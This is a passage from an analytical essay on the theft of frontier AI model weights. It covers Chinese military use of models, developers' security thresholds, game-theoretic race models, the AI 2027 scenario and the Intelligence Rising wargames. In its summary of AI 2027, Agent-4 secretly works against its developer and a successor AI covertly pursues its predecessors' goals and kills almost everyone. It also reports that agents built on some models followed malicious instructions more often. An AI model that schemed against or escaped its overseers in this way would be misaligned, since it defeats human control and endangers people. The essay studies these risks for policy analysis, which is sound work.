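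American testers can already study Chinese models this way because the models' developers publish the weights. CAISI found that AI agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American models.

For this purpose, a stolen model doesn't have to be better than the free ones. An old model stays useful to a foreign spy as long as the target country's agencies rely on it. An agency can reduce the risk by retraining its copy, adding other checks or switching models, although related models often share weaknesses. No public evidence shows that any state has used stolen weights this way.

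### What do Chinese military researchers use?

The best evidence of what China's military wants comes from its own procurement documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Such requests show what the PLA hoped to buy, but not whether the systems worked or whether anyone used them.

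Chinese military researchers have also worked with American open-weight models. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang) describes how researchers, some from PLA institutions, built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned it on only 100,000 records of military dialogue. A Meta vice-president doubted that so little data could achieve much, and Reuters could not confirm the tool's capabilities.

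On 31 July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that included Cheung's research. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries the Reuters report, researchers in PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. Reuters describes 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung suggests that what appears to be the same unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

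Another group used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that monitors social media. The review also covers distilled models for drones and for recognising targets at sea, but the published account doesn't say they were distilled from American models.

The papers don't show that distillation has produced Chinese models as good as the best American ones, although SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) says it has. Most of the experiments involved models from 2023 and 2024, and Cheung calls the role of distillation in Chinese AI important but "not decisive". He warns that the papers show the minimum that Chinese researchers can do, because military journals publish results one to two years late and the most sensitive work may never appear.

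Neither account describes the use of stolen weights. The PLA would probably still use a stolen model if it had one, since Unit 96941 went to some trouble to get a private imitation of a much weaker model. How much military advantage it would gain is far less certain.

### How do developers set their thresholds?

Developers try to decide in advance, through their safety policies, which capabilities call for stronger security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company thinks every developer should do from what it plans to do itself.

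| What the model can do | Security against theft recommended for all developers | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new types of these weapons | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
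| Automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress | Roughly SL4 | Research into much stronger security, and logs of all critical development work |

A fourth threshold concerns sabotage by the AI itself. None of the four specifically covers hacking, although hacking is probably where a stolen model would help a spy agency most. Anthropic can still act without a threshold, as it did in April when it held back Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

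Since May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections have excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders who work for a foreign state from the threats they are meant to stop. Anthropic explained that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. That commitment was in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, included a promise to pause if the required measures weren't ready in time. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development mainly in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and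 when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. Zvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic's defence is that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This argument is partly persuasive for theft, because a thief who can't get into one company may be able to steal a similar model from another. But it doesn't justify weak security at a developer whose model is well ahead of the others, because the thief would have no good substitute to steal.

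Anthropic later changed the thresholds themselves. In May, it rewrote the threshold for new types of weapons. In July, it decided that the research threshold would not count as crossed if AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale more directly. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework had two levels, High and Critical, which it did not map to RAND's scale. A model at High needed adequate safeguards before release, while one at Critical also needed them during development. Requiring safeguards during development makes sense for theft because the weights can be stolen before the public has heard of the model.

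Two models released in September 2026 show how much depends on the choice of categories. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Its 2025 framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If the classification is right, a spy agency would want to steal Astra. Announcing the classification also helps spies identify Astra as a target.

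Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not the one for new types (CB-2). It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for a CB-1 model and roughly SL4 for a CB-2 model. That distinction fits the danger from terrorists, but it is little help in judging how useful Opus 5.5 would be to a foreign army or intelligence service.

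### Should faster AI research trigger the highest level of security?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, would ask for more than any of these policies. He argues that a developer should have SL5 protection for its weights by the time AI speeds up the developer's research tenfold. By SL5 he means that even a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. Soon afterwards, he says, the developer should protect its algorithmic secrets equally well and stop outsiders from secretly using its models on its own machines, for example to design weapons.

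"Tenfold" could mean that AI progress is ten times as fast, or only that researchers get ten times as much done. These are very different if progress also depends on chips for experiments. If researchers' work counts for 30 per cent of progress, as in the earlier example of a research budget, ten times as much of it would only double the pace (10^0.3 ≈ 2). Doubling is also Anthropic's threshold for research. Greenblatt thinks SL5 is probably justified even at that pace, whereas Anthropic recommends roughly SL4.

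One critic with a background in computer security replied that nobody could protect files in daily use against such an operation for two years. He also expected developers to reject the necessary isolation because it would nearly shut them down. He would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft. But he doubted companies would do that either, because they would have to admit their defences were likely to fail.

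Timing is a problem for any threshold. Suppose a developer needs six months to be sure that a model has crossed a threshold, and another two years to build the security it calls for. If it waits for confirmation, it will have the model for two and a half years before the protection is ready. To be ready on time, it would have to start two years before the crossing. (The times are invented.)

A developer can easily start strengthening security too late. In February 2026, Claude led so little of Anthropic's research that the need for strong security would have seemed distant. Six months later, it led about a quarter of that research.

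It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's research threshold requires AI progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI. In the company's example, computing and better methods together would normally make training nine times as effective in a year, and would have to make it about 81 times as effective to meet the threshold. A doubling of the pace is well within METR's plausible range for October, so METR's estimate is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

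Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for less demanding protections. For instance, a developer could start building SL4 facilities when AI leads a tenth of its research, without waiting for proof that progress has doubled. Starting too early would waste money and inconvenience researchers, but a developer that started too late couldn't get back any weights that a spy had already copied.

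## What do formal models of races say about theft?

A theft would also change how the developer and its rivals behave. A leader whose rival has almost caught up might skip safety tests to stay ahead, and a company that expects thieves to copy its models might spend less on building them. Researchers study such reactions with formal models, where a few players each choose what is best for them under stated rules. Researchers can use these models to check whether an argument follows from its assumptions, but they can't use them to estimate how likely any outcome is, because the numbers in them are mostly invented.

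### How a smaller lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

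If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is higher by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it concedes, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore concedes when

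(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the follower overtake, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but argue for it in words. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it with explicit payoffs.

If e is 0.8 and a theft cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.125, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent. The last row of the table applies the same payoffs to a theft the leader doesn't know about, a case the original model leaves out.

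| Case (e = 0.8) | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, lead of 0.4 | Leader | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Known theft, lead of 0.1 | Leader | 87.5% | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Secret theft, lead of 0.1 | Follower | 60% | 0.08 | 0.4 |

When the leader knows about the theft, the thief is worse off too, because it still loses the race but to a less careful winner. In this model, a follower gains from theft only if the stolen weights put it in front or the leader doesn't notice. When the theft is secret, the leader keeps its safety level at 0.5 and the follower wins with a level just under 0.4.

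A leader that only suspects a theft can stay at 0.5 and lose if the suspicion is right, or drop to 0.125 and win either way. If the follower can respond to its choice, the leader should drop only if it is at least 89 per cent sure of the theft (0.375 ÷ 0.42). In this example, a vague fear of theft does not make the leader less safe.

A very large lead also protects safety. A theft that cut the lead from 1.6 to 0.9 would change nothing, because the leader can maintain full safety with any lead above 0.8.

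In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team moves only once and its capability is fixed, so the model cannot represent theft, sabotage or reactions to a rival's moves. It also treats every precaution as a delay, though some precautions, such as finding faults early, can save time.

### What if spies only learn who is ahead?

A spy may bring home a rival's model or methods, or only the news of how good they are. The example above was about losing the model. For the effect of news, Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8:

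| µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 81% | 79% |
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. But real developers know roughly how good their own models are, so spying would move them from knowing only their own capability (third column) to knowing everyone's (fourth column). That lowers the risk slightly when µ is 0.5 or 1 and raises it when µ is 2. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and a weak team seldom wins if µ is large. When teams know everyone's capability, they take risks whenever the race is close, however strong they are.

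Espionage doesn't quite fit any of these conditions, because it may give one side information about the other but not the reverse. A related model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) covers races between states that don't fully know each other's capabilities. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes its central question as how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. The stakes also matter in *Racing to the Precipice*. When enmity is at its maximum, revealing every team's capability never makes the race safer than when teams know only their own.

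*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that openness can help. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research.

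Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the middle range runs from a hazard rate of 0.5 to 1, in the model's units of time. If safety research advanced at nine-tenths of top speed, the range would be 0.1 to 0.2, so pacing could last at a much lower risk.

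Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their models until release. If release comes three months after development and safety research moves at half speed, a firm that abandons pacing gains a lead equal to a month and a half of work at top speed before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before release is short enough, and the limit depends on the danger. With a constant hazard and the values from the same example, raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest delay that pacing can survive.

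News about unreleased models would shorten the delay, so leaking it might support restraint. Fudenberg and Koh would prefer the news to come from evaluators such as METR working inside the companies. Their result differs from that of *Racing to the Precipice* because the firms in their model can respond to a breakout by racing, while the teams in Armstrong's model can't respond to anything.

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, firms improve only through their own work, so there is no theft or other leakage of technique. Adding a theft might make pacing easier. A leader may prefer to keep racing because slowing down means giving up its lead, and a firm whose lead a thief has already erased has less to give up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the leader takes more risks when its lead shrinks.

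### What does leakage do to a pause?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, does include leakage in a model of a leading country and a follower. Each month the follower advances through its own research and closes a fixed share δ of the gap by picking up the leader's methods. Gan calls this second process algorithmic diffusion. It covers every route by which methods spread, and the model has no separate event for weight theft.

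Diffusion slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Gan assumes a six-month lead and a catch-up time of twelve months, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These figures are consistent only if diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, and it depends heavily on the assumed lead. In the simpler version with constant research speed, the share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month one.

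Halving diffusion, Gan's rough stand-in for better security of methods, adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. If the leader uses the time gained from halving diffusion to pause longer, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 per cent. Those percentages depend on the scenario's assumption that development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

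A theft would close part of the gap at once. In the constant-speed version, a theft that halved the gap on the day the leader stopped would cut the catch-up time from twelve months to about eight. The time falls by less than half because the theft removes the part of the gap that diffusion would have closed fastest. A perfect copy, put to use immediately, would cut the catch-up time to zero.

The catch-up time also limits how long two countries can keep an agreement to pause. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other fails to respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If timely detection reduces the cheater's payoff to 1, a 32 per cent chance of such detection is enough to deter cheating (3.2 − 2.2 × 0.32 ≈ 2.5).

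Timely detection gets harder during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7. Shorter catch-up times require more intensive monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, monitoring stops being worth it when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out any agreement.

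Theft would use up this time suddenly instead of gradually. The case in Gan's model closest to a complete theft is two countries with equal capability and equal chips. They can't sustain an agreement if a secret lead of six months would be decisive, but they can sustain one for about a year if the lead would need to be twelve months. A thief with fewer chips would advance more slowly, leaving the other side more time to respond.

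*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models a race between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. In the model, the two would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever its rival does, so both choose it. By contrast, MAIM, the deterrence scheme proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), relies on the threat of sabotage to discourage bids for dominance.

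Root finds that decisive new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all increase the instability. The result for repeated play is surprising, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cooperate because they can punish each other later. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's game once he adds growing risks that both countries share, including proliferation. Theft matters in his game because it endangers both countries, whereas in Gan's model the spread of methods helps the follower.

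### Would expected theft reduce investment?

Economists have long argued that companies spend too little on research when others can copy the results, because the company pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. AI companies that expect theft could spend too little on research for the same reason.

Suppose a company can spend $5 billion on a model that will earn $1 billion a month for six months, when a better model will replace it. There is a 40 per cent chance that a thief starts selling access to a copy after two months. If the thief takes half the customers, the expected earnings fall from $6 billion to $5.2 billion, and the company still invests. If the thief takes all of them, the expected earnings are $4.4 billion, and it doesn't. (All the numbers are invented.)

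A commercial thief would struggle to take that many customers, because it would probably lack the chips to serve them and its copy would soon be out of date. Many businesses also wouldn't risk buying from a seller of stolen software or moving their work to a supplier they don't know.

These protections are weaker for military uses. An army or intelligence service can benefit from a stolen copy without taking any of the developer's customers. Theft therefore takes away more of the return for a government that pays for a secret model to gain an advantage over another state than for a company that sells chatbots.

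A follower that expects to steal the next model may also spend less on its own research. But it needs skilled researchers to use what it steals, so cutting too much would make the theft less valuable.

### Could better security speed up the race?

If rivals will soon steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and developers have less reason to hurry. Better security would make winning more valuable, so it might make developers race harder.

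*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how strong this effect could be. In its model, three companies decide how much of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. The takeoff in the table runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field.

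| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head starts count twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Baseline race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Head starts count half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Head starts don't count | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Every company publishes its findings at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

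Publication slows the companies because none can get ahead. It also means that each company's findings improve everyone's models, so each bears all the danger its own research adds, which is another reason to slow down.

The last row is the closest these models come to a world where nothing stays secret, but theft would only partly create such a world. A thief keeps its own improvements private and needs time to use what it steals. If that takes three months, a company that finishes one month before its rivals keeps that whole month's advantage. Expected theft would therefore give a company that is far ahead less reason to go faster, but would do little to slow a close race.

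Gan also leaves out customer revenue and the foreign rivals that would read the published findings. The model fixes the amount of computing in advance, so it can't show whether leaks would reduce total investment.

Another reply comes from the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's safety is the lead divided by enmity (Δ/e). Theft can reduce both. It shrinks the lead, and if the losers can expect a share of the prize, it also lowers enmity by making losing less bad. In the earlier example, the lead fell from 0.4 to 0.1, so enmity would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 to keep the leader's safety at 0.5. That seems unlikely if the thief lacks the chips to make full use of the model.

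Developers could make losing the race less bad without letting anyone steal their weights. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If they pledge half, and each company considers the money going to good causes 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. With a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety then rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

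### Which results depend on the assumptions?

| Model | Does it include theft or leakage? | What happens as rivals become more equal |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Neither | The leader takes more risks, unless its lead is still very large |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Neither | The leader may find it easier to slow down |
| Gan, on agreements | General diffusion | The leader can't pause for as long, and agreements end sooner |
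| Gan, on companies | Full and immediate publication | The race slows, if everyone shares everything |
| Root | Proliferation, as a shared risk | Not the question he asks |

The most robust result is that a smaller lead leaves the leader less time to pause. This assumes only that the follower keeps advancing and that the leader wants to stay ahead. A smaller lead may also make the leader more reckless, but this is less certain because it depends on whether the rivals can respond to each other and reach a truce.

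Claims that theft would calm a race require stronger assumptions, because the leaks must be fast, nearly complete and mutual. Leaks from espionage rarely meet all three conditions.

The dates are the least reliable results. Gan's figure of 18.9 months comes from a game in which racing carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses the much higher risk from the scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4 of the pause, because before month 6.1 the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with an even more dangerous race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the agreement lasts about three days.

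## What does theft do in scenarios and wargames?

Scenarios and wargames include details that formal models leave out, such as quarrels inside governments, spies' mistakes and the time it takes to discover a theft. A scenario is a detailed story about a possible future. In a wargame, people play the rival sides, and a facilitator decides what their moves achieve. Both can show how a theft might lead to other events, but not how likely those events are, because the writers and facilitators choose much of what happens.

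### How does China steal Agent-2?

AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. China's spies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once. They could take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain improving its security first.

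In AI 2027, China's intelligence agencies wait before stealing a model. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which lets it improve its algorithms three times as fast. The company keeps the model private, but several of the people working on it are Chinese spies. In February the president decides against nationalising OpenBrain and only adds security requirements to its defence contract.

China steals the model before the requirements can help. The thieves use an insider's credentials to take over about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 per cent of the model from each, keeping the transfers small to avoid notice. The operation takes less than two hours. An AI that monitors network traffic detects the theft, and the company tells the White House.

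Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) gives the assumptions behind this episode. RAND's security levels do not include a probability, so Dean adds one. He assumes that a developer at a given level has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop from stealing the weights within two months. OpenBrain is at SL3 when the theft happens, so it can keep out leading criminal groups but not states. Dean also assumes that the American government learns of the theft within a month and that OpenBrain then needs about twelve months to go from SL3 to SL5.

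These assumptions rest partly on small polls. At a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would probably steal a frontier model from an American company before 2030, but people who attend such workshops may be more worried than most. In a second poll, ten people gave an average chance of 47 per cent that the government would discover a 2027 theft within a month. Dean adjusted this upwards and wrote the discovery into the story, although by his panel's estimate the theft was slightly more likely to stay secret for longer. Everything America does next in the story depends on knowing about the theft.

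### What does the theft change?

DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, on a mixture of mostly weaker chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes that Agent-2 helps DeepCent's engineers get these chips working together, so that within about a month the chips run almost as efficiently as American ones. The table gives Dean's figures for what happens next. A research speed of 2 means AI has doubled the pace of a company's algorithmic progress.

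| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's research speed | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's research speed | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| Security of OpenBrain's weights | SL3 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |

DeepCent nearly keeps up until April, then falls behind again. By August it is two months behind instead of six, but the gap represents more progress because OpenBrain's research has sped up. In 2026, OpenBrain worked at about 1.5 times the normal speed and made nine months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in six months. In the summer of 2027, it works at ten times the normal speed or more and makes at least twenty months' worth in two.

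DeepCent stays close because it has both the stolen weights and secrets leaked by OpenBrain employees. Dean guesses that at the end of 2026 about 20 of the 2,000 employees with access to important secrets are leaking them to China. One spy remains until August 2027 and passes on the design of Agent-3. The scenario therefore can't show how much the weights alone would have helped DeepCent.

America reacts by placing military and intelligence staff in OpenBrain's security team and launching cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing to an isolated site. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. In May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners and people sympathetic to AI safety, whom it sees as potential whistleblowers.

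These dismissals are an easily overlooked harm of theft. Even if the thief handles the copy carefully, the victim may respond by removing the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

### What follows in the two endings?

In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. The team wants to stop using it. Others reply that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company and government officials has to decide, and the story splits at that point.

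In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, gains the trust of the American government while a Chinese AI does the same in Beijing. The two systems encourage an arms build-up, then propose a peace deal under which a single new AI replaces them. The new AI secretly serves its predecessors' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain later shuts Agent-4 off. Its replacement, Safer-1, makes research 20 times as fast, while Agent-4 made it 70 times as fast, but people can follow Safer-1's reasoning. DeepCent is catching up, so to protect the lead, the president closes the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo and his co-authors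 wrote this ending to show humans staying in control, but they don't recommend it as a plan.

China steals Agent-2 in both endings of AI 2027, so comparing them doesn't show what effect the theft had. That would take a third version in which the theft fails. DeepCent would then be further behind, and the committee might find it easier to pause. But OpenBrain might still race against its American competitors, whose models by July are almost as good as OpenBrain's were in January.

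### Why does China steal the weights only once?

After the first theft, OpenBrain can't isolate all its data centres, because those used for training have to exchange weights quickly. It closes most other connections, monitors the rest more closely and adds encryption. Agent-3 is easier to protect because it is much larger, at about ten terabytes. OpenBrain also closes more of the fast connections, so a similar theft would take over three months. American intelligence agencies are confident that they would notice preparations for a bigger operation.

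By then DeepCent is only two or three months behind, so a stolen model that took more than three months to exfiltrate would be little better than DeepCent's own models when it arrived. But a member of the scenario's team later called the choice to include only one theft a toss-up, and thought it very plausible that China would also have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4.

A researcher who had commented on the draft went further, and now expects that China would have stolen at least the results of a later model's reinforcement learning, and probably its full weights. Developers seem to be moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and a thief might be able to compress the stolen data, for example by distilling the model. Limits on outgoing data give less protection to smaller files, because if ten terabytes take three months to copy, two terabytes take less than three weeks.

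He also pointed out that OpenBrain produces only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so a month-long operation has few chances to succeed. Slower progress would give spies more time, but it would also give defenders more time to reach SL5.

### How does the timetable compare with events?

The theft is set in February 2027, so nobody can check that prediction yet, but some of the conditions for the theft can be compared with evidence from 2026.

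| | In the scenario | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag in mid-2026 | About 6 months | 4–7 months for leading open-weight models |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | Doubled by December | Perhaps 2.4 times as fast at Anthropic in October |
| Security of the leading developer | SL3 by December | Probably SL2 and part of SL3 |
| Chinese developers | Merging into one national project | Still releasing rival models |
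| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | Sometimes only weeks |

The figure of 2.4 is a rough conversion of METR's estimate for Anthropic, which implied that AI had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, better algorithms normally account for half of all progress. If AI sped up only that half, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7). The lower end of METR's range matches the scenario's pace in early 2026, and the upper end matches March 2027.

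This agreement is closer than the authors expected. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI as capable as the scenario describes, but their median estimates were later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median estimate of when an AI would outperform the best human programmers.

The scenario may overstate China's computing power. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective compute for its automated research "intern" as DeepSeek had in total. DeepCent has half as much computing power as OpenBrain, but it draws on much of China's supply, while DeepSeek is only one company. With the invented budget shares used earlier for AI research, a thief with half the leader's chips would have about 62 per cent of the leader's research capacity, and one with an eighth would have 23 per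 cent. Without a national project to pool its chips, China would probably gain less from Agent-2 than DeepCent does in the scenario.

The assumption that one American company dominates now looks the least realistic. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from AI Futures Project, puts two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. Three near-equal companies would give spies three targets. If each independently had a 30 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). OpenBrain's own security would therefore do much less to protect America's lead.

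### What happens when people play it out?

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses and four AI companies.

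Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Teams divide their AI research between projects and choose up to two other actions, such as recruiting scientists or breaking into a rival's network. If a team acts in secret, the facilitator settles the result privately, so the victim of a theft may not learn of it immediately.

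Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets "one of the most common things seen in all games". That description covers both kinds of theft, so it doesn't show how often players stole weights.

Thefts matter most near the end of a game. Often one alliance is ahead in AI research and the other is better at hacking, so the second can steal the first's work, sometimes even when companies and governments have pooled their defences. If this happens on the last turn, both sides may have extremely powerful AI at once. The loser of a race may also attack to stop the winner from using its AI, though a sudden theft sometimes leads to negotiations instead.

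The rules make a last-minute theft dangerous. Each team that finishes such an AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and a single failure leads to a bad ending. If, to take an invented figure, each AI had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would fall from 70 per cent with one AI to 49 per cent with two. In reality the two risks might not be independent, since a copied model would probably share the original's faults.

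### How much weight should the games carry?

The number of thefts in Intelligence Rising is weak evidence about what real spies would do. The game gives each team a "cyber power" score to build up and use, which encourages players to hack each other. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or AI governance, or were training to, and many of them would already have heard warnings about stolen models. The three facilitators whose recollections the paper reports also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in the standard report form for only 17 games, so they relied heavily on memory for the rest.

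In almost every game, the facilitators offered teams the chance to delay their most powerful AI for safety reasons, and no team took it. Many of these players knew about the risks and argued for safety during the game, which makes this result harder to explain by what they already believed. It suggests that a close race can push even worried people to take risks, although these players were trying to win a game in which no lives were at stake.

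The games and AI 2027 also aren't independent evidence. AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises that its team ran and on comments from more than 100 people, many of them specialists in AI governance or technical work. When people from similar circles all expect China to steal the weights, they may be repeating the same assumption.

Exercises would be more informative if facilitators changed one assumption at a time. For example, they could run the same game with several groups, telling the victim about the theft immediately in half of the games and only at the end in the rest.

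## Would expected theft make great-power rivalry more stable?

In the AI 2027 scenario, a stolen model leads to cyberattacks and a military build-up around Taiwan. But if two great powers can each copy the other's best model, neither can expect to dominate for long, which could give them less reason to fight over AI. There is no confirmed theft of a frontier model to study, so we have to rely on arguments, the history of atomic spying and governments' reactions to other large thefts.

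### Why theft might calm the rivalry

A state may fear that a rival will use AI to gain what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Nobody knows whether AI could give a state that much power, but a government that believes it could may want to attack first. Burdette and Demelash study whether AI could lead states to start wars for this reason in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Clark (2025) sums up the answer in *Import AI 430* as yes, if people believe in powerful AI.

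Suppose that being dominated would cost a state 10, while an attack would cost 2 and always work. The state gains by attacking if it thinks its chance of being dominated is above 20 per cent. If that chance is 40 per cent without theft and 10 per cent with it, being able to steal removes the reason to attack. (All these numbers are invented.)

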